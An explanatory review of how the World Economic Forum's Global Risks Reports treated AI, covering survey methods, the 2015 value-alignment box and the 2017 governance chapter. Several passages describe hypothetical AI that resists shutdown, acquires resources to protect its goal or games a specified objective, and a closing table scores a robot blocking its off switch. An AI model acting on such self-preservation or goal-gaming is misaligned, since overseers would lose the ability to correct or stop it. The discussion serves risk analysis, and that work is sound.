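# Artificial intelligence in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Reports, 2006–2023

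## How the report works, and the technology risks it listed before 2015

The Global Risks Report is a yearly study of dangers that could harm many countries at once. It is published by the World Economic Forum, a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva, founded in 1971 and well known for its annual meeting in Davos. The first edition came out in 2006 and the eighteenth in 2023. An edition usually contains a ranking of named risks, which for most of the report's history has come from a survey of the Forum's network, and chapters that analyse a few risks in depth. Chapters in the 2015 and 2017 editions covered artificial intelligence (AI) at length, yet respondents to the 2023 survey still ranked the risk that included it last over a two-year horizon.

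### Who makes the report, and who answers the survey

Companies that sell insurance and advice about risk helped to produce the report for most of its history. The cover of *Global Risks 2007* lists the bank Citigroup, the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh & McLennan, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the risk centre of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. The insurer Zurich had joined by 2009. By *Global Risks 2015*, the corporate partners were Marsh & McLennan and Zurich, and the academic advisers were the National University of Singapore, the Oxford Martin School and Wharton. An advisory board, whose members included the economist Nouriel Roubini and Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford, also commented on the method and content. In *The Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum describes itself as the sole producer and thanks Marsh and Zurich for their part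 in earlier editions.

The Global Risks Perception Survey records the opinions of executives, officials, academics and people in civil society from the Forum's own network. Over 120 of them responded for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* (2009), over 200 for its *Global Risks 2010* (2010) and 469 for the 2012 edition. The number rose to almost 900 by 2015 and was around 1,000 for its *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018). Respondents are not a random sample of the public or of scientists, so the rankings reflect what one influential group believes.

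The 2007 report included a short passage on the mental short cuts that distort judgements of risk, and counted about 80 such biases. People think an event is more likely if something similar happened recently or comes easily to mind, and more severe if they can picture it vividly. If this is right, a technology that has never caused a famous disaster will tend to score low, however dangerous it is.

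The World Economic Forum's definition of a global risk has loosened over time. For the 2009 edition, a risk had to be capable of affecting at least three world regions on two continents, touching three or more industries and causing around US$10 billion of economic damage. It also had to threaten major human suffering and be too complex for any single group to deal with alone. The Forum dropped the requirement about human suffering a year later. By 2015 it defined a global risk as an uncertain event or condition that could do significant harm to several countries or industries within the next ten years. It distinguished risks from "trends", which are long-term patterns, such as ageing or urbanisation, that are already under way and can make risks worse.

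All these versions of the definition have a ten-year limit, so someone who expects a new technology to become very dangerous in 25 years has no reason to give it a high score today.

### From opinions to a ranking

In the early editions, experts, not the survey, ranked the risks. They placed each risk in a band of likelihood over ten years, from "below 1%" to "above 20%", and in a band of economic loss, from US$2–10 billion to more than US$1 trillion. Where it made sense, they also estimated severity by the number of deaths. The World Economic Forum applied actuarial principles where it had enough data, but in 2007 it had enough for only a few of the risks and relied on judgement for the rest. In 2010 that judgement came from experts at the partner organisations, while survey respondents picked, for each risk, the three others most closely connected to it. The World Economic Forum used their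 answers to draw a map of links between risks, and it cautioned that the links did not show which risk causes which.

By 2012 the survey respondents were rating the risks themselves. They scored each listed risk for likelihood and impact, and the Forum plotted the results on a chart with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. In the 2015 edition both scales ran from 1 to 7, where 7 meant very likely to occur on the likelihood scale and massive and devastating effects on the impact scale. In 2018 they ran from 1 to 5, and the impact scores were labelled minimal, minor, moderate, severe and catastrophic. In both years respondents also named three to six pairs of risks that they thought were most interconnected.

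Two scores make two rankings, and these can disagree completely. Take three invented risks on the seven-point scale:

| Invented risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Wave of payment-card fraud | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Drought in a major grain region | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Release of an engineered virus | 2.1 | 6.4 |

Card fraud ranks first for likelihood and last for impact, while the virus ranks last for likelihood and first for impact. The drought tops neither list, although it would come first if the two scores were multiplied (about 24, against 19 for the fraud and 13 for the virus). The Forum published the two lists side by side, so a headline about "the top global risk" depended on which list the journalist was reading. Rankings in the actual reports could differ nearly as much as in this invented example. In the 2018 edition, weapons of mass destruction ranked first for impact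 but outside the top ten for likelihood, while data fraud or theft ranked fourth for likelihood but outside the top ten for impact.

The 2023 edition uses a single score, severity, which respondents gave once for the next two years and once for the next ten. If they rate severity as they used to rate impact, the engineered virus goes to the top of the invented list, because its low likelihood no longer lowers its rank.

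All this makes it risky to follow one item through the years. The World Economic Forum warned under its table of top risks from 2008 to 2018 that the risks "may not be strictly comparable across years" because the definitions and the list had changed. Cyberattacks, income disparity and unemployment entered the list only in 2012, so their absence from earlier rankings does not show that people were unconcerned about them. Income disparity later dropped out of the ranking only because the Forum reclassified it as a trend. The list also changed length, with 23 risks in 2007, 36 in 2009, 50 in 2012, 28 in 2015 and 32 in 2023, and ranking eighteenth out of 50 is different from ranking eighteenth out of 28. The raw scores are not comparable either, because an impact score of 4 was the midpoint of the scale in 2015 but meant "severe" in 2018.

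### The technology risks of 2006 to 2014

In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017), Nicholas Davies and Thomas Philbeck, both of the Forum, recalled an early technology scenario in which the "elimination of privacy reduces social cohesion". It was a worst case, with a likelihood below 1%. Davies and Philbeck place it in the "second edition", in 2006. Either the edition or the year must be wrong, because the Forum's foreword to the same report dates the first edition to 2006, and the numbering of later editions agrees (2010 was the fifth, 2015 the tenth).

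Either the year or the word "second" is wrong, and the mistake is probably "second". *Nanotechnology risks assessed by the World Economic Forum*, an early 2008 article on the news site Nanowerk, describes the 2006 report as the programme's first and as an exercise in scenarios. The 2007 edition also has scenarios, but they are about a pandemic, climate policy and an oil shock, and the edition states that none of them is a best or worst case. A longer online version of the 2007 edition contained more scenarios, so there is a little doubt, but the privacy scenario almost certainly belongs to the first edition.

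Two of the 23 risks in the 2007 edition were technological. One was a breakdown of critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems and networks on which other essential services depend. The other was the emergence of dangers from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The experts thought almost all of the 23 risks were rising, but these two were among the exceptions. Networks were becoming more entangled and so more vulnerable, but companies were more aware of the problem and were paying for spare capacity. No major discovery had given anyone reason to reassess the risk from nanotechnology.

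That edition's pandemic scenario, set in 2008 and 2009, is more prescient than the rest. Speculation about a new virus spreads faster than the facts, people distrust official figures, and conspiracy theories target ethnic minorities. The World Economic Forum called this "infodemics" and argued that the public's reaction to an outbreak might matter more than the virus. In the same scenario, "black box" financial models fail to adjust to events, and the market panic continues. This raises a concern about relying on automated calculation, but the report does not develop it.

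Nanotechnology stayed on the list in 2008. Nanowerk reported that the Forum expected wider human exposure to make any accident more severe, and weighed this against the technology's many benefits. In 2009 the fraudulent use or loss of data became the third technological risk, and the only one of the three for which the experts didn't estimate possible deaths. In 2010 the Forum narrowed the nanotechnology entry to "nanoparticle toxicity".

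The 2010 report also gave weak computer security more space than its scores justified, as later reports would do with AI. It was not among the highest-scoring risks, but the World Economic Forum included it in a chapter on "risks to keep on the radar" because it suspected an "awareness gap". The report argued that finance, transport and energy had all come to run on computer networks, so a failure in one place could cascade into the others. It also argued that nobody had a clear reason to prevent this, because software developers, platform vendors and network operators were each trying to shift the liability to someone else, while end-users had little idea of the risk they were running. The report called for new infrastructure that was secure by default, a worldwide repository of malware and security breaches, and law enforcement that could work across borders.

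The list in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2011* (2011) included the breakdown of information infrastructure, the security of online data, and a new catch-all, "threats from new technologies". A year later the catch-all had given way to separate entries. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2012* (2012) had ten technological risks:

- critical systems failure, in which one weak point sets off a cascade through information networks
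- cyber attacks
- a massive incident of data fraud or theft
- massive digital misinformation
- unintended consequences of nanotechnology
- unintended consequences of new life science technologies
- unintended consequences of climate change mitigation
- proliferation of orbital debris
- vulnerability in the supply of minerals
- failure of the intellectual property regime

Cyber attacks, new to the list, ranked fourth for likelihood among all 50 risks. They scored highest for likelihood within the technological group, where critical systems failure scored highest for impact. Nanotechnology, which had been on every list since 2007 in one form or another, now scored low on both measures.

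The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013* (2013) kept several of these entries, with "unforeseen" in place of "unintended". Its main contribution on technology was a discussion of misinformation that spreads rapidly online, which the Forum called "digital wildfires". Davies and Philbeck, summarising the concern in the World Economic Forum's 2017 edition, wrote that trust was also eroding and that nobody had enough incentive to maintain good systems of fact-checking and quality control. They thought the problem had grown in the four years since, and linked it to the health of democracy. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2014* (2014) again focused on the internet, in a section titled "Digital Disintegration". By then survey respondents shared the concern raised in the 2010 report, ranking cyber attacks among the five most likely risks of 2014 and the breakdown of information infrastructure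 among the five with the greatest impact.

AI is not named in the lists of risks from 2006 to 2010 or among the ten technological risks of 2012. When respondents in those years rated a technology by name, it was nanotechnology, the life sciences or the internet. The reports may still have covered AI in other ways. The 2011 risk "Threats from new technologies" is broad enough to include it, and a definition, a chapter or one of the speculative "X factors" that the Forum discussed outside its main list could have mentioned it. AI does appear in the wording of a listed risk in 2015, alongside 3D printing, geoengineering and synthetic biology, but that may not be its first mention in the reports.

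## The 2015 and 2016 editions: AI is named in the list of risks

In the 2015 edition, the broad technology risk was "massive and widespread misuse of technologies", which the World Economic Forum defined as misuse that causes human, environmental and economic damage. The entry named AI along with 3D printing, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and synthetic biology (building new organisms from standard pieces of DNA). Respondents, surveyed between July and September 2014, gave the whole group one score for likelihood and one for impact, so their views on AI alone can't be determined. The risk missed the top ten on both measures.

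The word "misuse" is also awkward because it suggests a person using a tool carelessly or with bad intent. If an AI system does harm because its designers gave it slightly the wrong goal, nobody has misused it in the ordinary sense. Yet the same edition treated this danger as the core problem with advanced AI, in a one-page box in its chapter on emerging technologies. Respondents had finished the survey months before that chapter came out, so their scores don't show what they thought of its argument.

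### Foreseen and unforeseen risks

The chapter, "Engineering the Future", is about how to gain the benefits of new technologies without the harm. The World Economic Forum used two older cases to show why this is hard. Fossil fuels lifted many people out of poverty but also caused climate change. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes the ammonia in artificial fertiliser, greatly increased food production but damaged biodiversity. Even if people had known this in advance, they would still have had to decide whether the benefits were worth the harm.

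The Forum divided the risks into foreseen and unforeseen. The foreseen risks included leaks from trials of genetically modified crops, storage errors like those in 2014 at American laboratories handling lethal viruses, theft, hacking of medical implants, and chemical or biological warfare. Unforeseen risks come mainly from technologies that create fundamentally new capabilities, and the Forum named synthetic biology and AI as such technologies. Laboratory tests cannot fully assess these risks, because some uses and effects become apparent only after the technology has spread. Faster computers and a more connected world make both kinds of risk worse, and so does the growing complexity of the technologies, which regulators struggle to understand.

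The World Economic Forum added that some of these risks could be existential, meaning they could endanger the future of human life. It cited a short 2009 essay on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The essay is about machines far cleverer than people, so AI was part of the case for existential risk from the start. However, the division into foreseen and unforeseen does not suit AI very well. The box on AI describes a specific way things could go wrong, and a danger described in that much detail is at least partly foreseen.

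Two other boxes cover biology. In one, Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, considers whether a single person might one day make a virus as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as flu. The other is about gene drives, genetic changes engineered so that more than half of the offspring inherit them, which lets them spread through a wild population.

### Why these technologies are hard to regulate

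The World Economic Forum began its discussion with gaps in the existing rules. Regulators had long tightly controlled autopilots on commercial aircraft, but no satisfactory national or international policies existed for drones, which can also fly themselves.

It was also unclear whether new rules should be national or international. Harm can cross borders, which favors international agreements, but countries have to turn an agreement into national rules before it can be fully enforced, and their attitudes differ. Americans accept genetically modified food more readily than Europeans do. The European Union has adopted the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful, while Americans have more faith that a technical fix will be found.

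Timing may be the most serious difficulty in regulating AI. If regulators are too strict early on, a useful technology may never develop, and if they wait too long, the damage may be permanent. The World Economic Forum suggested that research, development and use might each need different oversight. It noted that international agreement took 60 years for biological weapons and 80 for chemical weapons, and concluded that it is never too early to start talking. This point came from an interview on 12 November 2014 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

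Someone also has to take responsibility. Google Glass (a computer worn as spectacles), self-driving cars and health care by mobile phone all rely on internet standards but have effects well beyond the internet. Often there is no procedure for deciding which regulator, if any, should deal with such a product.

Another dilemma is how to balance precaution against innovation, because some useful inventions are risky even to test. A new organism, for example, might escape and do damage. The World Economic Forum also worried that if governments did nothing, religious movements and campaign groups might step in and stifle innovation, and companies might regulate themselves to prevent this. Its example of private regulation was Facebook, which was making people use their real names and removing pictures it believed most users would find offensive.

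The social and ethical questions were the broadest. Even a temporary loss of jobs could unsettle countries that already had high unemployment. If technology can improve people's bodies and minds, societies will have to decide whether this is a right or a privilege for those who can pay. Public feeling also affects the rules, though it is a poor guide to danger. Countries around the world have banned human cloning, but people sympathize so easily with Paro, a robotic baby seal that keeps people with dementia company, that they may overlook concerns about its safety. The Forum thought it would be fairly easy to get near-unanimous public support for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as it had been for landmines.

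The World Economic Forum recommended rules that change with the evidence, and more dialogue between regulators, scientists and the public. This is reasonable but vague, because the Forum did not propose a particular law or suggest who should convene the dialogue.

### The box on AI

The acknowledgements credit the box on AI to Russell and Bernhard Petermeier of the World Economic Forum. Its title, "Artificial intelligence – rise of the machines", is more sensational than its content. Petermeier and Russell began with recent successes, such as IBM's Watson computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Google's self-driving car covering hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads. But they also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation from the 1980s that computers can do well at intelligence tests and draughts, but it is very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive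 things and move around. A machine that could do any human job was still out of reach.

Petermeier and Russell reported that the most-cited living AI scientists still expected human-level AI in the second half of this century, if not sooner, and much more intelligent machines within years or decades after that. Their source was a 2014 survey by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom. They did not say how many scientists had replied or how much the answers varied, so readers of the box cannot judge how reliable the forecast was. The forecast also lay mostly outside the ten-year limit in the World Economic Forum's definition of a global risk.

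They wrote that a successful transition to such machines could raise productivity and living standards enormously, but that a bad one could be catastrophic, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the latter. They dismissed the Hollywood scenario in which a machine suddenly becomes conscious and malicious. According to Russell, the core problem is value alignment, which means aligning the goals of AI with human goals.

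The argument is roughly as follows. People build a machine more intelligent than themselves and specify a goal that differs slightly from what they meant. The machine pursues the goal as specified, using whatever resources would help. When people notice, they may be unable to stop it, just as chimpanzees cannot stop humans from doing what they want.

A company might, for example, tell a very capable system to minimise customer complaints. The company wants satisfied customers, but the system could also meet its goal by making it impossible to complain. With a weak system, this would be a nuisance that someone could quickly fix, but the argument is about systems that can foresee the fix and prevent it.

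For the step about resources, Petermeier and Russell cited "The basic AI drives" (2008), in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. Critics can object that designers might learn to specify goals well enough, or that machines might never become so much more capable than the people supervising them. Petermeier and Russell did not address these objections in the box, but they claimed only that it is "not clear" that people could stop such a machine. They also offered no solution there, although Russell proposed one in the 2017 edition.

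Much of the World Economic Forum's material on extreme risks came from a small group of people. The remark about existential risk came from an essay by Bostrom, the word "catastrophic" from his book, and the forecast from a survey he co-wrote. The box presents Russell as an authority and co-author of the leading AI textbook, but only the acknowledgements show that he helped to write the box. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the chapter is better evidence that the Forum's staff were willing to listen to these researchers than that experts in general agreed with them.

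Most of the box is about nearer-term problems. Petermeier and Russell expected AI to replace human labour, partly or wholly, in many occupations within a few decades, and doubted that workers could retrain fast enough. Earlier technologies had created new kinds of jobs as they destroyed old ones, but unemployment caused by AI might be permanent, because AI could be better than people at the new jobs as well.

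The law did not yet clearly cover machines that make their own decisions and can physically hurt people. A self-driving car may have to weigh the risk to its passengers against the risk to pedestrians, and it was unclear what redress someone would have if they thought it had chosen wrongly. Several countries were also developing weapons that could choose a target and open fire without human intervention, and Petermeier and Russell found the Geneva Conventions unclear on who would be accountable for a violation. People would still program these weapons, so the dispute was about whether human control ends once they are deployed.

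The box's last example was finance, where programs can make millions of economically significant decisions before a person can notice and react. The World Economic Forum printed that a trading event in May 2012 nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital, but the event took place on 1 August 2012, which is also the date in the web address of the Reuters story cited in the box. Reuters called it an error by Knight Capital in its headline, so it is a better example of the dangers of speed and automation than of machine intelligence.

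Petermeier and Russell ended by calling for forward-looking work in many fields. The box on gene drives has a more specific recommendation, that scientists and regulators agree in advance on rules for research, testing and release.

### Reactions to the chapter

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge called the report "lucid", reproduced most of the passage on alignment, and said it was encouraging that extreme technological risks were still receiving attention. It also observed that the passage reinforced the message of two of its advisers, Bostrom and Russell. Russell had helped to write the passage. The centre was also linked to the report through two of its founders. The World Economic Forum's team had interviewed the astronomer Martin Rees, and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn sat on an expert council that the Forum thanked for its contribution.

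Andrew Maynard, a scholar of technological risk, was more measured in *World Economic Forum highlights risks of emerging technologies* (2015). He welcomed the chapter as a critical step but pointed out that specialists had been working on these problems for well over a decade. Research on nanotechnology had already produced many ideas about governance, which people were now applying to synthetic biology, AI and other fields. He still thought the existing effort was nowhere near sufficient, and wanted more research funding from industry and government and much more public engagement.

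The World Economic Forum's *The genie of emerging technology* gave business readers a different emphasis. In it, John Drzik, an executive at Marsh and a member of the report's steering board, presented synthetic biology and AI as candidates for "the next cyber". He wrote mostly about unemployment and liability, and mentioned the existential threat only as something that "some have even posited". He did not mention alignment, but his recommendations were more concrete than the chapter's. They included wider disclosure, so that outsiders could assess risks properly, and binding international protocols in place of general principles.

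### The 2016 edition

A year later the broad technology risk was renamed "adverse consequences of technological advances". Its definition covered intended and unintended harm from advances such as AI, geoengineering and synthetic biology. This was an improvement, because the risk now clearly included harm from a machine that correctly pursues a badly specified goal. AI still shared a single score with the other technologies. Almost 750 people rated the 29 listed risks for the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2016* (2016). The Wharton School (2016) mentioned growing links between the technology risk, unemployment and social instability.

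The edition's special subject was international security, including the effects of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the World Economic Forum's name for the current wave of digital, physical and biological technologies. More than 250 people took part in consultations over a year to produce three scenarios for 2030. The text of the scenarios, which the blog Strategic Study India (2016) reprinted, does not name AI or autonomous weapons, although the conclusion of the 2015 edition had warned of a possible arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

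Technology has a more general role. In "Walled Cities", inequality divides societies, and insurgents, terrorists and criminals use new technologies against overstretched security forces. In "Strong Regions", authoritarian leaders persuade people to accept mass surveillance and divide up the internet, while automation lets companies make goods close to their customers, which reduces world trade. "War and Peace" comes closest to the worries of 2015. Emerging technologies put many people out of work, which adds to unrest and nationalism. Then a cyberattack on one country's critical infrastructure kills people, and the country blames another state and retaliates with conventional weapons. The accused state denies involvement and believes the retaliation was unprovoked. Other countries join the conflict, but none uses nuclear weapons.

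In that last scenario, leaders under pressure from angry populations make the fatal decisions themselves. The participants did not explore what might happen if machines chose the targets or reacted faster than the leaders could. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Technologies* (2016), an article published that November, directly addressed AI and weapons. The first danger it listed was that waging war might come to seem easier, and it compared the coming divide between countries with and without the new weapons to the one nuclear weapons had created.

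## The 2017 edition: how to govern emerging technologies, and the risk of AI

For the 2017 edition, the World Economic Forum asked respondents about AI separately from geoengineering and synthetic biology. The main list kept the broad technology risk, with one score for all of them, but the Forum added questions about 12 emerging technologies, including "artificial intelligence and robotics". It described these as machines that can substitute for humans, increasingly in tasks that involve thinking and fine motor skills. The entry still didn't correspond exactly to AI, because someone worried only about factory robots would have marked it too, and the Forum put "neural network processing", on which much of modern AI depends, under "new computing technologies".

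### The survey of 12 technologies

The survey ran from 7 September to 15 October 2016. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported nearly 900 experts when it announced the first results in Dubai that November, but almost 750 in the full report in January. According to an appendix, it received 989 responses and dropped those that were less than half complete, which left 745. It did not explain the figure of nearly 900, which may come from a partly cleaned version of the data. Of the 745, about 47% worked in business and only 16% gave technology as their field of expertise.

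Respondents rated how likely each technology was to bring "significant benefits" within ten years, and how likely it was to bring "severe negative consequences", from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The 12 technologies averaged 5.6 for benefits, which corresponded to a likelihood of 55% to 75% on the World Economic Forum's scale, and 3.8 for negative consequences, which corresponded to 25% to 45%. No technology scored higher for negative consequences than for benefits.

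Respondents were probably optimistic, as the Forum concluded, but the wording of the questions exaggerates their optimism, because "significant" is a weaker word than "severe". Someone who expects a technology to do moderate good and moderate harm could, without contradiction, give it a high score for benefit and a low score for harm. The scores also measure only likelihood, so a respondent who saw a 10% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, and no chance of any lesser disaster, would have had to give it a low score for harm.

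AI and robotics ranked first for benefits, negative consequences and the need for better governance, according to *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017), the World Economic Forum's press release for the report. The chapter on the survey describes AI's score for benefits only as above average. Benefits exceeded negative consequences by the most for energy technology and by the least for geoengineering.

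Each respondent chose the three technologies, out of 12, that most needed better governance. If people had chosen evenly, each technology would have received 25%. *Emerging Technologies Generate More Hope than Fear*, a commentary by Charles Hughes for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, reports that 46% chose AI and 42% chose biotechnology. If everyone used all three choices, the other ten technologies averaged about 21%. 3D printing got less than 10%.

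Respondents named AI nearly twice as often as they would have if their choices had been spread evenly across the 12 technologies. This doesn't show how many people thought its governance was inadequate, because every respondent had to name exactly three technologies, whether they considered all 12 badly governed or were content with all of them. Hughes missed this when he wrote that relatively few respondents believed these technologies needed better governance.

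The ranking for governance does not simply follow the scores for harm. The table combines the November ranking with the positions that the World Economic Forum's *What new technologies carry the biggest risks?* (2017) gives for eight of the technologies.

| Technology | Score for harm | Score for benefits | Rank for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | Above average | Above average | 1 |
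| Biotechnologies | Above average | Above average | 2 |
| Energy capture, storage and transmission | Below average | Above average | 3 |
| Blockchain | Above average | Below average | 4 |
| Geoengineering | Above average | Below average | 5 |
| Neurotechnologies | Average | Average | 6 |
| Linked sensors | Above average | Below average | 7 |
| New computing technologies | Above average | Above average | 8 |

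*Do you understand the risks of technological progress?*, published by the World Economic Forum in March 2017, called it curious that geoengineering and linked sensors ranked so far behind AI and biotechnology in need for better governance, although respondents thought them about as likely to do harm. The survey's definition of governance may partly explain this. It covered rules and institutions that "maximize the benefits" of a technology as well as limit the harm, so a technology with few expected benefits has less to gain from governance. That would also explain why energy, which hardly any respondents feared, came third.

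It does not explain the low rank of new computing technologies, which scored above average on both measures. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Respondents tended to be least confident about the technologies they rated high for harm and low for benefits. The number of news stories about whether people should fear AI had also risen steadily from 2013 to 2016, and the 2007 edition had warned that people judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind.

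For each of the report's five categories of risk, respondents also chose the three technologies that would make it worse. AI and robotics came first in the economic, geopolitical and technological categories, but not in the environmental or societal ones.

### Regulated biotechnology and unregulated AI

Nicholas Davies (spelled Davis in some copies of the report) and Thomas Philbeck wrote the chapter on the survey and the one on AI that follows it. They started from a concern similar to one in the 2015 edition, that governments might regulate too early or too late, but paid more attention to investors. A lack of rules can also delay a useful technology, because investors will hesitate to fund something that governments might ban after a scandal.

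Good governance therefore has to be stable and predictable enough for companies and scientists to plan around, and it has to earn the public's trust before anything goes wrong. Self-driving cars will inevitably cause some accidents, and Davies and Philbeck thought that calls for a ban would depend on whether people trusted the oversight of the cars. Yet the rules must change quickly, since new capabilities can appear without warning when two technologies are combined. These aims conflict, because a rule that officials can rewrite in a month gives an investor little certainty over ten years. Davies and Philbeck described the conflict well but did not say how to resolve it.

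The World Economic Forum gave two examples of slow regulation. The American aviation authority took eight months to let Amazon test a drone model. The model was obsolete by then, and Amazon ran its trials in Canada and the United Kingdom instead. A company applied in 1995 to sell genetically modified salmon in the United States and received approval in 2015, but still could not sell the fish because the labelling rules were not ready. The Forum added that caution is prudent where health or the environment is at stake.

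Biotechnology and AI topped the governance ranking, but governments regulated only biotechnology heavily. The United States issued its first federal framework for biotechnology in 1986, and 196 countries have ratified the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. AI had little regulation of its own in most of the world. Davies and Philbeck attributed this to its being a "general purpose technology", used in many fields that already have their own rules. Data rules covered online translation and search, international standards covered industrial robots, and ordinary product certification covered household robots. American policy dealt with finished products such as automated vehicles, not the underlying systems.

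A vote for "better governance" could therefore mean different things. For AI it might mean that someone should start regulating it, and for biotechnology that regulators should work faster or do less. Hughes emphasised that better governance need not be stricter, and warned that one accident might lead to a rush of rules that would stifle innovation. By contrast, Margareta Drzeniek-Hanouz, who led the World Economic Forum's work on risks, called for greater regulation of AI and robotics in City A.M.'s *Artificial intelligence and robots are one of the biggest technological risks*. Survey respondents were not asked which kind of change they wanted.

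### The chapter on AI

Davies and Philbeck began by reporting that investment in AI start-ups rose from US$282 million in 2011 to almost US$2.4 billion in 2015. They also reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were funding professorships and hiring university researchers directly.

The 2017 edition divided AI into two kinds. Narrow AI solves specific problems, such as trading shares or keeping a car in its lane, and all systems at the time were narrow. The edition described artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not yet exist, as the equivalent of "human-level awareness". "Awareness" is an unfortunate word, because in the 2015 edition Petermeier and Russell had dismissed the scenario of a conscious machine.

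Most of the chapter is about problems that narrow AI was already causing or could soon cause. Programs that learn from data can pick up biases from it. Microsoft had taken down Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot, after it made racist remarks, and critics had objected to search engines' results for queries involving race. Davies and Philbeck also pointed out that how much an error matters depends on where it occurs. A bug that freezes a phone app is tolerable, but a bug in a weapon or a navigation system could kill people. The chapter would have been stronger if it had connected these two points, because an engineer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but a bias learned from millions of examples may not be in any particular line.

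Some experts proposed running AI systems in a "sandbox", an experimental space cut off from other systems. Davies and Philbeck saw that this would be hard to reconcile with how people were already using AI. The legal assistant ROSS needed online databases, IBM's Watson read electronic journals, and the program TextRunner succeeded because it explored the web unsupervised. Isolating a system makes it safer by removing much of what makes it useful, so companies have a commercial reason not to do it.

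The Global Risks Report 2017 said that governing AI would require ethical standards, expectations about how applications should behave, scenarios for putting them into use, and ways to decide who is responsible when an autonomous system acts. It expressed doubt that regulators could do this in advance, because policy-makers often lack specialist knowledge, researchers can work outside established institutions, and technologies that are harmless separately may be dangerous in combination. Its one practical suggestion was to regulate the products through which AI works, as the US Department of Transportation had done in a guide to automated vehicles. But the guide did not address AI applications directly, and this approach offers little help with a system that has no single product or purpose.

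Forecasts of AGI ranged from the 2030s to never. Davies and Philbeck thought it prudent, and perhaps "morally obligatory", to consider how to avoid an existential threat, since an AGI might learn to improve itself until it became a superintelligence. They also considered another route to superintelligence, in which people enhance their own intelligence with biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. They concluded that superintelligent systems were "for now, only a theoretical threat". That was a fair description in January 2017, but a theoretical threat can still justify preparation if preparing takes decades.

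Davies and Philbeck wrote that leading scientists and entrepreneurs had published an open letter on robust and beneficial AI in "late 2015", but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published it in January of that year. The mistake probably came from the related article cited in the footnote, which Russell and two colleagues published in the winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*. The chapter's sources again came partly from a small circle. It cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three times, and Russell contributed a box.

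### Rickli on autonomous weapons

Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, wrote the chapter's other box, on lethal autonomous weapons. Countries had been discussing these weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014 without agreeing on what to do. Rickli gave two reasons to worry about them, one about the law of war and one about the balance of power.

For the first, he cited AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. Some of its moves puzzled observers. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explained that the program chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. Rickli argued that a weapon built on the same logic would violate the principle of proportionality, because it would treat a victory that required killing one adversary the same as one that required killing 1,000.

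Rickli's reasoning is valid, but AlphaGo is weak evidence that weapons would behave this way. The program ignored its margin of victory because its designers made winning its only goal, and in Go a win by half a point counts as much as any other. Designers of a weapon could include a penalty for deaths. If they didn't, the result could be worse than Rickli suggested. If one plan had a 90% chance of success and killed one person, while another had a 90.1% chance and killed 1,000, a system designed only to maximise its chance of success would choose the second rather than be indifferent between them.

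Rickli also misapplies the law of armed conflict. Proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. It does not limit the number of enemy soldiers an army may kill. His argument works if "civilian" replaces "adversary", but then the designers have to state how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Commanders judge this case by case, and there is no agreed formula. The difficulty of writing down what people want is a better reason for concern than AlphaGo's behaviour.

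Rickli's second argument is about swarming, in which many weapons attack at once and overwhelm the defences. If a ship can shoot down 20 drones and 100 arrive together, 80 get through. He thought that strategy since 1945 had given priority to defensive systems, which kept the peace by deterring attacks. Once swarms can defeat those systems, whoever strikes first has an advantage, so deterrence would give way to pre-emption and an arms race.

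The history is questionable. Nuclear deterrence has depended mainly on the ability to retaliate, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because they thought strong defences would be destabilising. But Rickli's conclusion does not depend on this premise, because swarms that could find and destroy the weapons a country keeps for retaliation would create the same pressure to strike first. He thought it might already be too late to ban autonomous weapons, and that it would certainly be too late once armies had deployed fully autonomous ones.

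### Russell on machines that let people switch them off

In the 2015 edition, Petermeier and Russell described value alignment without offering a solution, but Russell proposed one in his 2017 box. He called value alignment the "King Midas" problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

The computing pioneer Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that people could turn off the power at strategic moments. Russell replied that a superintelligent machine would probably have taken steps to prevent this. As Omohundro had argued in 2008, protecting itself helps a machine achieve almost any fixed goal.

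Russell proposed giving the machine the objective of achieving what people truly want, without specifying what that is. The machine would have to learn this gradually by observing what people do, and would remain uncertain about it in the meantime. He wrote that this uncertainty might even lead a machine to let people switch it off, but did not explain why.

In an invented example, a household robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being good for its owner, worth 10 points, and a 20% chance of being bad, worth −20 points. The owner knows whether the plan is good or bad.

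| What the robot does | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan and blocks the off switch | +10 | −20 | +4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes the plan and leaves the switch working | +10 | 0 | +8 |

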